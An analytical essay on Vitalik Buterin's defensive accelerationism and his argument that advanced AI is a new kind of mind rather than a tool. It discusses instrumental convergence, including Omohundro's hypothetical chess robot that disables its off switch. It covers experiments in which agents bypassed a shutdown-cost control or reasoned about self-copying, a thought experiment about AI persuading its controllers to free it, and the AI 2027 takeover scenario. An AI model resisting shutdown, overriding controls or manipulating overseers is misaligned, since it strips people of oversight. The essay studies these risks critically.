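# Advanced AI as an independent agent or a tool in defensive accelerationist thought

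## Defensive accelerationism and its exception for AI

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is the view that people should speed up the technologies that help them protect themselves and that spread power widely, and be more selective about the rest. The programmer Vitalik Buterin named the view and gave its first full statement in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator), and his dislike of central operators is evident throughout the essay. Buterin is enthusiastic about technology in general but makes an exception for advanced AI, which he regards as different in kind from earlier inventions.

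### Effective accelerationism

Buterin was answering *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published a month earlier by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). Andreessen argued that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology causes, and that free markets are the best way to get more of it. He called for accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he argued that the creators of a new technology keep only about 2% of its value and the rest goes to everybody else, so slowing inventors down mostly hurts other people. He made no exception for AI, which he described as one more machine that works for people, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder". Nordhaus's figure describes how people divide the gains from an invention, but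 not how large the harms are or which inventions cause them, and Buterin's disagreement begins with those harms.

Andreessen ended with a list of "patron saints", headed by the Twitter handles of two founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a user called Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, who debated the matter with Buterin in person in a 2026 podcast, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

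The e/acc argument is stranger than Andreessen's. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from thermodynamics. They hold that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings, and that life, evolution and intelligence are all cases of this tendency. They see capitalism as another, because it moves resources towards the organisations that make use of them. From there they argue that a market with many competing experiments will find good uses for a new technology faster than any planner could, and that regulation does harm by reducing the variety of experiments. They want to accelerate the whole process towards an end point they call the technocapital singularity.

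They base the claim about variety on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the theorem's simplest form, if each type in a population multiplies at its own fixed rate, the average rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the rates, so more variety brings faster improvement. But "fitness" in the theorem means only the rate of multiplying. Applied to technology, the theorem supports the claim that a varied market will quickly select whatever spreads fastest, but it doesn't show that this is good for anybody. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the nutrients in her body would be useful elsewhere in the ecosystem.

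Jezos and bayeslord do not insist that humans should remain central. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they compare people who fear more advanced forms of intelligence to a species that fears its own evolutionary offshoots. Andreessen, by contrast, calls the machinery of technology and markets pro-human. Accelerationists therefore have two quite different pictures of AI, as a servant in Andreessen's manifesto and as something closer to a successor in the founding notes of e/acc. The e/acc founders are closer to Buterin than to Andreessen on what AI might become, but they disagree with Buterin about whether to welcome it.

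### What the d stands for

Buterin has a lot of sympathy for e/acc. He thinks the US drug regulator is far too slow to approve new medicines, and that people notice the victims of a failed experiment more readily than the victims of a delay. But he objects that acceleration by itself has no direction. Some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and he does not expect the pursuit of profit to select them. He cites two environmental successes that he says the market did not achieve unaided. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of research funded and carried out by people who worried about the climate.

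The letter d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and Buterin explains the other three in terms of defence. He defines an attack broadly, as anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to. A technology favours defence if it makes attacks easier to withstand. Decentralisation adds the condition that people can protect themselves without handing power to a large central body. Buterin links defence to democracy through a historical conjecture that free and loosely governed societies last longer where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and do badly where it is hard, as on the Eurasian steppe. Differential refers to developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Buterin took this idea, known as differential technology development, from writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out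 how to do the most good.

Buterin's Swiss example is weaker evidence than he suggests, since a few well-chosen regions cannot establish a general law. Castles also favour defence, but they kept feudal lords in power. Buterin (2025) acknowledged this in *d/acc*, writing that he meant the Swiss kind of defence and not the castle kind. Decentralisation is therefore a separate requirement, because defence alone does not guarantee it.

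Clean indoor air is probably the easiest of Buterin's examples to follow. An epidemic grows as long as each infected person infects, on average, more than one other, and it dies out when the average falls below one. Filters, better ventilation and far-UVC lamps, whose short-wave ultraviolet light disables germs in the air, all lower that average. They do so for every airborne disease, including those not yet identified or deliberately made. A school or an office can install them without waiting for the government, nobody has to order people to stay at home, and they seem hard to use as weapons. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fizzles out in two months because filtering has already slowed it and about 60% of people take simple precautions, such as wearing a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus. These figures come from a fictional scenario rather than an epidemiological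 model, but the mechanism is standard epidemiology.

Other technologies that pass the same test include hardened phone operating systems, open-source vaccines and Community Notes, a Twitter feature that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it. Buterin concedes that a technology can be both offensive and defensive, or change from one to the other over time. He classes nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral.

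In the 2025 essay he also showed how the parts of d/acc depend on one another by removing each in turn. He thinks decentralised acceleration without defence leads to a world of constant danger, where somebody eventually poses as the protector and keeps power permanently. Defence under central control is risky because the centre can itself be the source of the danger, or can be wrong, as when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. People who want defence without acceleration give up enormous benefits and will lose ground to whoever quietly keeps accelerating.

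Distrust of central control matters particularly for AI, because many proposals for making AI safe would hand its development to a single trusted body. In nine social media polls, Buterin asked his followers whether they would prefer advanced AI to be delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by one group with a ten-year lead. He varied the platform and the proposed monopolist, which was a company, a government or an international body, and a majority chose delay in every poll. The samples were small, and people who follow the founder of a decentralised ledger are not representative of the public.

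### The exception

Buterin is confident in technology because of its record. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which both world wars and the Spanish flu are visible but small next to the upward trend. Contraception, telephones, aeroplanes and the printing press all had opponents. He grants that these inventions harmed people who depended on the old order, but argues that on balance "the pessimists have invariably turned out wrong". He treats climate change as a major exception to the general improvement, but it does little to weaken his confidence. He thinks one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next fixes, provided that people work at it.

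Buterin does not apply this reasoning to AI, which would mean expecting disruption and alarm, followed by better AI that repairs what early AI broke. He writes that people who dismiss worries about AI think of it as "just another technology", but that it can also be seen as "a new type of mind that is rapidly gaining in intelligence". He thinks this mind has a serious chance of overtaking the human one.

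The exception depends on a claim about what kind of thing AI is. That claim does not follow from d/acc and needs its own support. A supporter of d/acc could classify AI with computers and aircraft, then sort its uses into protective and aggressive ones. Buterin himself expects the philosophy to hold up even if fears about AI prove largely unfounded. The exception is not based on AI's danger either, since he also worries about engineered viruses and military technology but calls neither of them a mind.

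The essay appealed to people who agreed on little else. Rob Wiblin interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a strong interest in AI risk. He thought the essay might be the only text that both Andreessen and a well-known social media account devoted to AI doom had ever shared with approval. Because Buterin clearly favored technology, his argument that AI is an exception was harder to dismiss as habitual pessimism.

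### Language models, agents and superintelligence

Most of the AI in this debate is built on language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes some text and gives a probability for every possible next fragment. Developers set the numbers by training the function on enormous quantities of text. To produce an answer, a program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Further training, on instructions and on problems with checkable answers, turns the model into a useful chatbot such as ChatGPT, the AI that most of Buterin's readers knew in 2023. A model on its own produces text in response to a request and does nothing between requests.

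An AI agent is what a developer gets by placing a model in a loop with software tools and some form of memory. Suppose that a user asks for a fault in a program to be mended:

1. The surrounding software gives the model the request, along with a list of the tools it may use, such as opening a file or running a test.
2. The model produces text that names one of the tools and what to do with it.
3. The software carries out that step and adds the outcome to the text, which serves as a working memory. Longer jobs may also need notes in files, so that information survives when the text grows too long.
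4. The software runs the model again on the extended text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit that somebody has set.

The user specifies the task, and the model's output determines the steps. The model can be the same one used in a chatbot, but the surrounding software and the accounts and permissions people have connected to it are different.

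Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that coding agents became able to complete hours-long software tasks during 2025. Linford (2026) reported in *AI agents cross from answering to acting on your behalf* that by August 2026 agents could also trade real money on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, operate a web browser and send text messages for their users. The underlying models had advanced just as fast. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) described two years of progress as going from chatbots to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

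Two further terms describe how capable an AI is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, at about their level. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all such work. The boundary of AGI is vague and depends heavily on which tasks one counts. In the 2024 interview, Buterin expected future historians to date the start of roughly human-level AI to 2022 or 2023, whereas the critics he was answering in January 2025 thought AGI was still about three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that.

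Ability also differs from independence. A system that outperforms every living mathematician might sit idle until someone types in a problem, while a much weaker agent could run unsupervised for days. In the same interview, Buterin described the choice as between "the next big tool" and "the alternative to man", and said that AI had so far been entirely a tool, something that acts as part of a person's own activity and stops when the person stops directing it. Wiblin thought it could plausibly be both. They did not settle which property, if any, would make an AI system an actor in its own right rather than an instrument. It might be working unsupervised for long periods, having goals or interests, or being able to copy or improve itself.

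## The argument that AI is a new kind of mind and not another tool

In the 2023 essay, Buterin argues for the AI exception mostly through comparisons and stories. Put as a series of steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The good record of technology is a record of tools.
2. AI is a new type of mind, and it may overtake human mental faculties.
3. When a more capable kind of being appears, the earlier kind loses its position.
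4. So the good record of technology does not carry over to AI.

The argument concludes that the trend from earlier inventions cannot simply be extended to AI, which is a weaker claim than a prediction of disaster. Buterin writes that with AI people are on "much less well-trodden ground", and somebody could agree with that while expecting AI to turn out well. Because the conclusion is limited, the argument does not require certainty about its middle steps. It needs only a serious chance that AI differs from earlier inventions in a way that matters.

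### The record of tools

Buterin groups together technologies that include social media, guns, the printing press and the wheel. Each does something when a person uses it, so the first premise is true of his examples. His claim that the pessimists were always wrong is harder to accept. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) lists asbestos, CFCs and DDT among the dangerous technologies that people chose to restrict or give up. He adds that people did this even where the industries were enormously profitable.

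These cases make technology's record less impressive, but they also help explain why it might not hold for AI. CFCs, for instance, could not obstruct the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased them out. Much of technology's good record comes from such corrections, which take years and require people to stay in charge while they work out what went wrong. If an AI system could obstruct the correction, or do irreparable harm before anybody attempted one, past success at correction would be a poor guide.

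Historical records such as life-expectancy charts cannot show a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to make them. This limits what we can learn from the past about threats to the whole species, but it applies to engineered viruses as much as to AI, so it does not set AI apart.

### Ability and purpose

The word "mind" in the second premise covers both ability and purpose. The claim about ability has held up well, because AI has advanced a lot since the chatbots of 2023.

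The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) why an intelligent system should want anything at all. It might play chess, write emails, manage somebody's money and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of these things. Most technology performs tasks, and when people say it has desires, they are speaking loosely. Gallow sets this worry aside to examine what would follow if an AI did have desires, but the worry is a fair objection to anyone who infers desires from intelligence.

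Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that although nobody has shown that intelligence must come with goals, companies will probably build systems that pursue them, because a system that can carry out a complex plan can replace paid labour. The second premise is therefore plausible for agents, at least if "mind" requires only skilled pursuit of an objective. It would be a further claim to say that these agents have interests of their own.

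### The new apex species

Buterin thinks AI could become "the new apex species on the planet" and that very few past events compare to such a change. He lists humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single-celled life, the origin of life and "perhaps the Industrial Revolution, in which machine edged out man in physical strength".

The monkeys fit his argument best. Humans never set out to defeat them, and many species survive. But monkeys have lost their position in the sense that their future in a forest now depends mainly on what people want to do with the forest. The other biological examples fit less well. Single-celled organisms still vastly outnumber all other organisms and thrive inside larger bodies, and the origin of life displaced no earlier kind of being.

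The Industrial Revolution fits oddly on the list because it was a technological change. Steam engines became far stronger than any person, but people still owned them. When handloom weavers lost their livelihoods, the people who gained were factory owners. If the Industrial Revolution belongs on the list, then something can surpass humans in an important ability and remain a tool, which makes the contrast Buterin is trying to draw less clear. Taking the Industrial Revolution off the list makes the contrast clear but leaves no technology on it, so someone still has to show that AI belongs with new forms of life rather than with steam engines.

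A defender of Buterin could answer that people kept control of engines because they could outthink them. Someone weaker than a machine can still design a brake for it, but people may have no comparable advantage over a machine that is better than them at design, planning and persuasion. This seems to me the best reading of the comparison, and it gives a reason to treat thinking as special, since people use it to control everything else.

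Even so, four events are too few to establish a law. In the biological cases, natural selection had given the newcomers needs of their own, and they competed for food and space from the start. Engineers do not have to build AI that way. A surgeon may know far more than her patient and want only to help him, and a mind could likewise think better than humans without acting against them. The third premise therefore doesn't follow from the second without a reason to expect superior ability to lead to displacement.

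### Instrumental convergence

Buterin links the idea of AI as a new kind of mind to possible harm mainly through instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents have similar intermediate goals even when they differ greatly in their final goals, the ones they pursue for their own sake. He mentions that consuming resources and staying safe would serve almost any final goal. The Earth is full of resources, and humans could threaten a superintelligent system's safety, so such a system might harm people without hating them.

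The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was an early proponent of this argument. In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he used a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. He predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources.

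Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games, and its owner plans to switch it off tonight. It expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if it doesn't. If an attempt to disable the switch has a 60% chance of succeeding, the robot can expect 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 wins from trying, so it tries, although nobody gave it a fear of death. It would make the same choice if its goal were to calculate digits of pi or count grains of sand. More computing power and money would also help with all these goals, which is why resources appear on the list beside survival.

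In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form and combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about the decimals of pi could still have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. A modest goal might not prevent this. A system that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check would add less than the last, but if the system cared about nothing else and checking had no drawbacks, it would have no reason to stop.

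Orthogonality shows only that such a system is possible. To argue that one is likely, Buterin adds that nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of loving and protecting people that would hold up in unexpected situations. He calls the whole argument speculative but thinks it deserves at least some worry because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. Much of the most careful scrutiny came after his essay.

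### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he would likely fail. He also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving itself first would only delay the delivery.

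Gallow supposed that an AI's desires were drawn at random from all possible desires and used decision theory to work out which choices would become more likely. He found that the AI would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and choose actions that gave it more choices later. He did not find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. These results depend on the assumption that the desires are random, which is a strange one to make about a system that a company has trained for particular work. Gallow grants the assumption mainly because the argument for catastrophe relies on it.

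In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. They argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue it. This objection affects Buterin's argument less than Bostrom's, since Buterin mentions only resources and safety.

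How much power an agent would pursue is a further matter. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

| Claim | What it means | Thorstad's example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realization | Certain things would help with a wide range of goals | Money would help him achieve many of his goals |
| Goal pursuit | Many intelligent agents would probably seek those things | Most people sometimes seek money |
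| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Many would seek them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity | Very few people seek control over everyone |

An argument for catastrophe has to establish the last of these. Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A second goal changes the chess robot's behaviour in the same way. If it counts defying its owner as a loss equal to 700 games, disabling the switch is worth 600 − 700 = −100, so it leaves the switch alone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without necessarily destroying every competitor.

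Whether an AI would have the second goal depends on its training. Thorstad doubts that a capable system would take instructions as literally as in the older examples. He asked GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that the aim was to save lives. This is reasonable evidence that language models can recognise a monstrous reading of an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do when a harmful shortcut was less obvious and nobody had asked about it.

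Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. In a simplified version, the agent can either enter a permanent shutdown state or go into a room with three other states, any of which it can stay in. If four different rewards are randomly assigned to the four states, shutdown has the highest reward one time in four. An agent that cares about the long run therefore avoids shutdown in three-quarters of cases. The full theorem generalises this counting argument, and Turner and colleagues conjecture from it that such agents will also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

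Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, the same counting argument implies that the agent goes to Dreamland 97% of the time. Either the danger has an easy remedy, or a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. I find this persuasive against the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't answer the chess robot example, which depends on a particular goal and not on counting possible ones.

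### When convergence would matter most

Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. In some comparisons between two options, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the one that gives it more power. In many others, neither option gives more power in any sense that would predict which one the agent will choose.

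Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto eliminates one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost raises one outcome's probability to one half and leaves the others at one sixth each. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome should take the veto, which guarantees it a good result, while the boost gives it only a five-sixths chance. An agent that wants just one outcome should take the boost, which gives it a one-half chance instead of the veto's one third. Predicting which option an agent will prefer therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

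This difficulty disappears when an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Agents with nearly any goal would favour having it, and would find power close to it nearly as attractive. The thesis therefore predicts most about an AI with a good chance of controlling almost everything, and much less about one among many rivals of comparable strength. Bostrom himself warned that competition between powerful agents might importantly qualify his examples. This is awkward for d/acc, because the more successfully its supporters spread power, the weaker this part of the case for the AI exception becomes, although Buterin doubts that a balance among superintelligent AIs would last.

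Recent experiments fit this mixed picture. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models ordinary office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a useful but unapproved shortcut. In one task, an automatic cost control was about to stop an AI training run, and the agent could either save the work and request an extension or disable the control. Across all seven tasks, the agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the approved procedure could not succeed, as means-end reasoning would predict. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. The low overall rate suggests that instructions usually outweighed the usefulness of the shortcut, much as scruples outweigh the usefulness of money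 in Thorstad's argument.

If training a model towards goals reliably produced convergent behaviour, more of that training should produce more of the behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this on a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 scenarios, on matters such as avoiding shutdown and making copies of itself. The share of answers containing instrumentally convergent reasoning was 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning, reached 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end. The peak is uncertain because two AI judges agreed on only about 55% of the answers there, and the study measured written answers rather than actions. Neither experiment offered an AI anything close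 to absolute power, so neither tests the situation in which Tarsney expects the thesis to matter most.

### The eight-year-old's slave

Buterin also suggests that a superintelligent machine could persuade people to give up control of it. If you were legally the slave of an eight-year-old child, he asks, could you convince the child to sign a paper setting you free, given a long time to talk? He hasn't run the experiment, but his instinctive answer is "a strong yes". A human giving orders to a superintelligent machine would be in the child's position, with legal authority over something that understands far more.

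The story makes it easy to believe that authority on paper is fragile. But readers supply the motive themselves, because anyone would want to escape slavery. The instrumental convergence argument was supposed to show that an AI would want to escape too, and the thought experiment cannot replace it. The child in the story is also alone, while real children who inherit fortunes have trustees and courts to protect them from clever adults. People might rely on other machines and on rules that no single person can sign away. Those protections would help only if the AI could not also outwit or persuade the people and machines enforcing them.

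The adult in the story could take control even without wanting to escape. Suppose the adult is devoted to the child. The child still gives the orders but relies on the adult to explain what is possible and what will happen, and before long the adult is effectively running the household. Buterin fears this outcome as well. Many people told him that the superintelligent future they would most like to live in was the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's novels where humans live comfortably alongside AIs called Minds. He objects that the Minds make all the important decisions and that the humans are in effect pets. Humans would lose their position without any hostility from the AIs, though whether a protected and comfortable life is a loss depends on how much one values being in charge.

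### Competition and chess

Buterin's remaining argument is that, given any competition, civilisations in which humans "take a back seat" would outperform those in which humans insist on control. This argument does not depend on what an AI wants. A person who must approve each decision slows the system down and usually knows less than it does. Whoever drops the approval step gains an advantage, and rivals have to do the same or fall behind. He therefore considers the world of *Star Trek*, where human crews command intelligent computers, a temporary stage before computers control the ships entirely.

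Nielsen replies with the example of chess, a highly competitive game in which programs are vastly better than people. Humans nevertheless remain in control, and there is no sign of the programs taking over the world championship. He thinks Buterin's argument has some truth but a narrower scope than it seems.

The example answers Omohundro by showing that superhuman ability can exist without ambition. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) explains that a chess program searches among positions on a board and its goal has no meaning outside that search, so no amount of computing power would lead it to defend its power supply. The robot in Omohundro's example is a different kind of system. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on his website, it seeks money for chess books and tutors, which would require reasoning about shops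 and teachers as well as chess. Language-model agents are closer to the robot in this respect. They can process a description of their own shutdown, and in the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, disabling a shutdown control was an action available to them.

The chess example is weaker evidence against the claim about competition than it looks. Humans still hold the world championship because its organisers admit only humans, and the public wants to watch people play. The organisers also have to guard against players who secretly consult engines, since a player who did so would win. Nielsen's objection holds for some other activities where human participation is much of the point, but not for armies or trading firms, where a rival that leaves its decisions to machines can win and nobody can disqualify it.

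## How Buterin's account of the AI exception changed from 2023 to 2026

Buterin returned to AI many times after the 2023 essay, and his reason for treating it as an exception changed. In 2023 he mostly stressed that AI might outthink people, and by early 2026 he was warning about AI that runs without them. His wording shifted from intelligence to independence, but he had worried about independence from the start, and two of his later essays are mainly about the gap in power between whoever has the best AI and everybody else.

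### Independence in the 2023 essay

Buterin introduced the exception in 2023 by describing a mind that was rapidly gaining intelligence. But he also warned in that essay of AIs "acting independently of humans", and his remedy, which did not involve keeping AI less intelligent than people, makes little sense unless independence was a large part of the problem. As he later summarised the plan, developers should first build AI as tools, not as highly autonomous agents. They should then use virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals between a brain and a machine, to link people and AI more and more closely. The plan ends with a superintelligence that is part human and part machine.

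FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin* described the reasoning behind the interfaces. Reading a chatbot's answer and typing a reply takes a person several seconds. An interface could cut this to milliseconds, so that a person could take part in each decision instead of only approving a finished plan. Buterin thought this would be safer and would leave people with "meaningful agency". But a faster connection does not make a person think faster. People need about a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light, so an AI that makes a hundred choices a second would still make most of them alone.

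Both the good and the bad future Buterin described in 2023 therefore include superintelligence. They differ in whether people are part of that superintelligence. Its intelligence explains why the bad future would be so dangerous, but independence was already the property Buterin wanted developers to avoid.

### AI that could carry on without people

In December 2024, in response to news about OpenAI's latest work, Buterin posted a definition of AGI on X. He defined it as an AI that, if all humans vanished one day and it had a robot body, could carry on civilisation by itself. Buterin admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but he thought it captured the difference many people sense between familiar AI, a tool that needs people to keep directing it, and AGI, a form of life that could support itself. Coinlive had published an English version of the post by 22 December, and ChainCatcher's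 *Vitalik* has another. The two differ in small details and read like translations back from Chinese, so they may not preserve his exact words.

Buterin defined superintelligence as the point at which human participation no longer adds anything productive. He noted that board games reached that point only in the past decade. A chess program passes this test in its own field, since a human adviser would only make its moves worse. But it is not self-sufficient, because it would stop as soon as the power failed. An AI no cleverer than a competent engineer, on the other hand, might pass the AGI test if it could mine, build and repair well enough. In 2023 Buterin had treated rising intelligence and the arrival of a new species more or less as one process. His new definitions separated the two and made self-sufficiency the mark of the new life form. He said that both AGI and superintelligence scared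 him, AGI because of the obvious risk of losing control.

The definition covers only what an AI could do if left alone, so Buterin still needs instrumental convergence, or something like it, to explain why an AI would choose to do it.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a similar milestone in the newsletter she edits, Planned Obsolescence, and compared it with Buterin's. She asks whether a population of AIs, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Unlike Buterin's test, which concerns only ability, hers also depends on what people have already handed over to AIs. If humans still built and maintained the power stations, an AI with all the necessary skills might fail her test because it could not get enough robots working before the grid broke down. She thought AIs would more likely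 than not reach the milestone within ten years, partly because she expected companies to automate the whole supply chain as soon as they could.

Cotra watches this milestone because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. But she adds that AIs might take over the world while still relying on people for important physical work. Self-sufficiency therefore matters much more for human extinction than for loss of control, the risk Buterin mentioned in his post.

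### Mecha suits and the people who wear them

In the anniversary essay of 5 January 2025, Buterin turned the contrast into advice for developers, telling them to build "mecha suits for the human mind" rather than "new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life". A mecha suit, in science fiction, is a large armoured robot that moves with the person inside it. Buterin argues that such a system responds regularly to its user's intentions, so it would not do anything catastrophic unless the user wanted it to. For users who do want that, d/acc already proposes better defence, its answer to dangerous people with powerful tools.

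The policies he attached to this distinction were new. In 2023 he had not proposed a specific way to slow dangerous AI, and people working on AI safety told him that defensive technology would arrive too late without one. He was wary of rules tied to current technology. California's failed bill SB-1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

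Buterin's first choice was to make users legally liable for harm that their AI causes. Users who might have to pay damages have a reason to prefer an AI that checks what they want. Some users are too poor or too anonymous to sue, but the average customer of an AI company is not, so the company has a reason to build products that are less likely to get its customers sued. He accepted that developers, and companies that run AI as a service, might have to bear some liability too. He also suggested holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment while causing a catastrophe, which would encourage them to secure that equipment.

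User liability works well for mecha suits, which always have a wearer, but badly for the systems Buterin most wanted to discourage, because a fully self-sustaining AI may have no user. Liability would then have to fall on whoever built or released it. But Buterin also thought it reasonable for the law to put a "tax" on control, so that people who keep control of what they build owe the public something in return. He had in mind open-source software, whose makers give up control when they publish it, but the same principle would reward the maker of an autonomous agent for giving up control of it. Liability also does not restrain armed forces, which Buterin considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

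If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer laptops. The hardware would keep running only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not quietly exempt a favourite company. He expected that merely having this system in place would do developers little harm.

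The pause would stop both tools and independent agents. A hospital's diagnostic system would lose its computing power along with any agent that had gone rogue. Buterin would use the pause if there were signs that "near-superintelligent AI" was beginning to risk catastrophe. So although he drew the line at self-sustaining life in the same essay, his condition for taking the strongest measure still depended on an AI's intelligence as well as its behaviour.

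Five days later he posted a shorter version on X, which CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks* quoted. It described AI done wrong as making "independent self-replicating intelligent life". He had replaced "self-sustaining" with "independent" and "self-replicating", neither of which means the same thing. A computer virus, for example, replicates itself but depends on other people's machines. He also wrote that making such life *without* the mecha suits would risk permanent human disempowerment. Taken literally, this allows for independent AI if people have become strong enough to live beside it.

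In the same exchange, Coinlive reported, Buterin distinguished two meanings of "agents". Sometimes the word refers to AIs that form complicated plans and act on them for days without human input, which worried him, but more often it means that a chatbot has replaced buttons and menus, which he welcomed. This distinction is more useful than a general warning about agents because it draws attention to how long an AI acts without human input.

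### How far ahead the leading AI is

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI by 2027. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 spreads factories across the world and then, in 2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, set aside whether superintelligence would come that soon or would be dangerous by default. He objected that in the scenario the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

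Buterin began with biological weapons. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut the spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune, so the measures would reduce that number to 15 ÷ 18, or about 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink. The multiplication assumes that people adopt all three measures and that none makes another less useful. An attacker could also choose something that does not spread through the air, and Buterin conceded that his measures would not stop mosquito-sized drones. But his argument did not require a perfect defence, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack with a good chance of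 partly failing.

The defences would be useless if the AI could hack them or talk people out of using them. Buterin thought security would eventually favour the defender, because a software company with a superhuman bug-finder could fix its code before releasing it. To counter persuasion, he wanted people to have an AI on their own devices that was loyal to them. This AI could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the one trying to persuade them, because they would no longer be facing the stronger AI alone.

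He concluded that whether the leading AI could easily eliminate everybody else is "a knob" that people can adjust. This changes his 2023 argument more than his new wording about independence does. In 2023 he argued that a more capable kind of being displaces the earlier kind. In 2025 he made displacement depend on how far ahead the leader is and how well everyone else has prepared, which d/acc tries to influence for every dangerous technology. Buterin kept part of the exception, though. He still wanted to slow superintelligent AI, which he thought would be safer if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and safer still in thirty.

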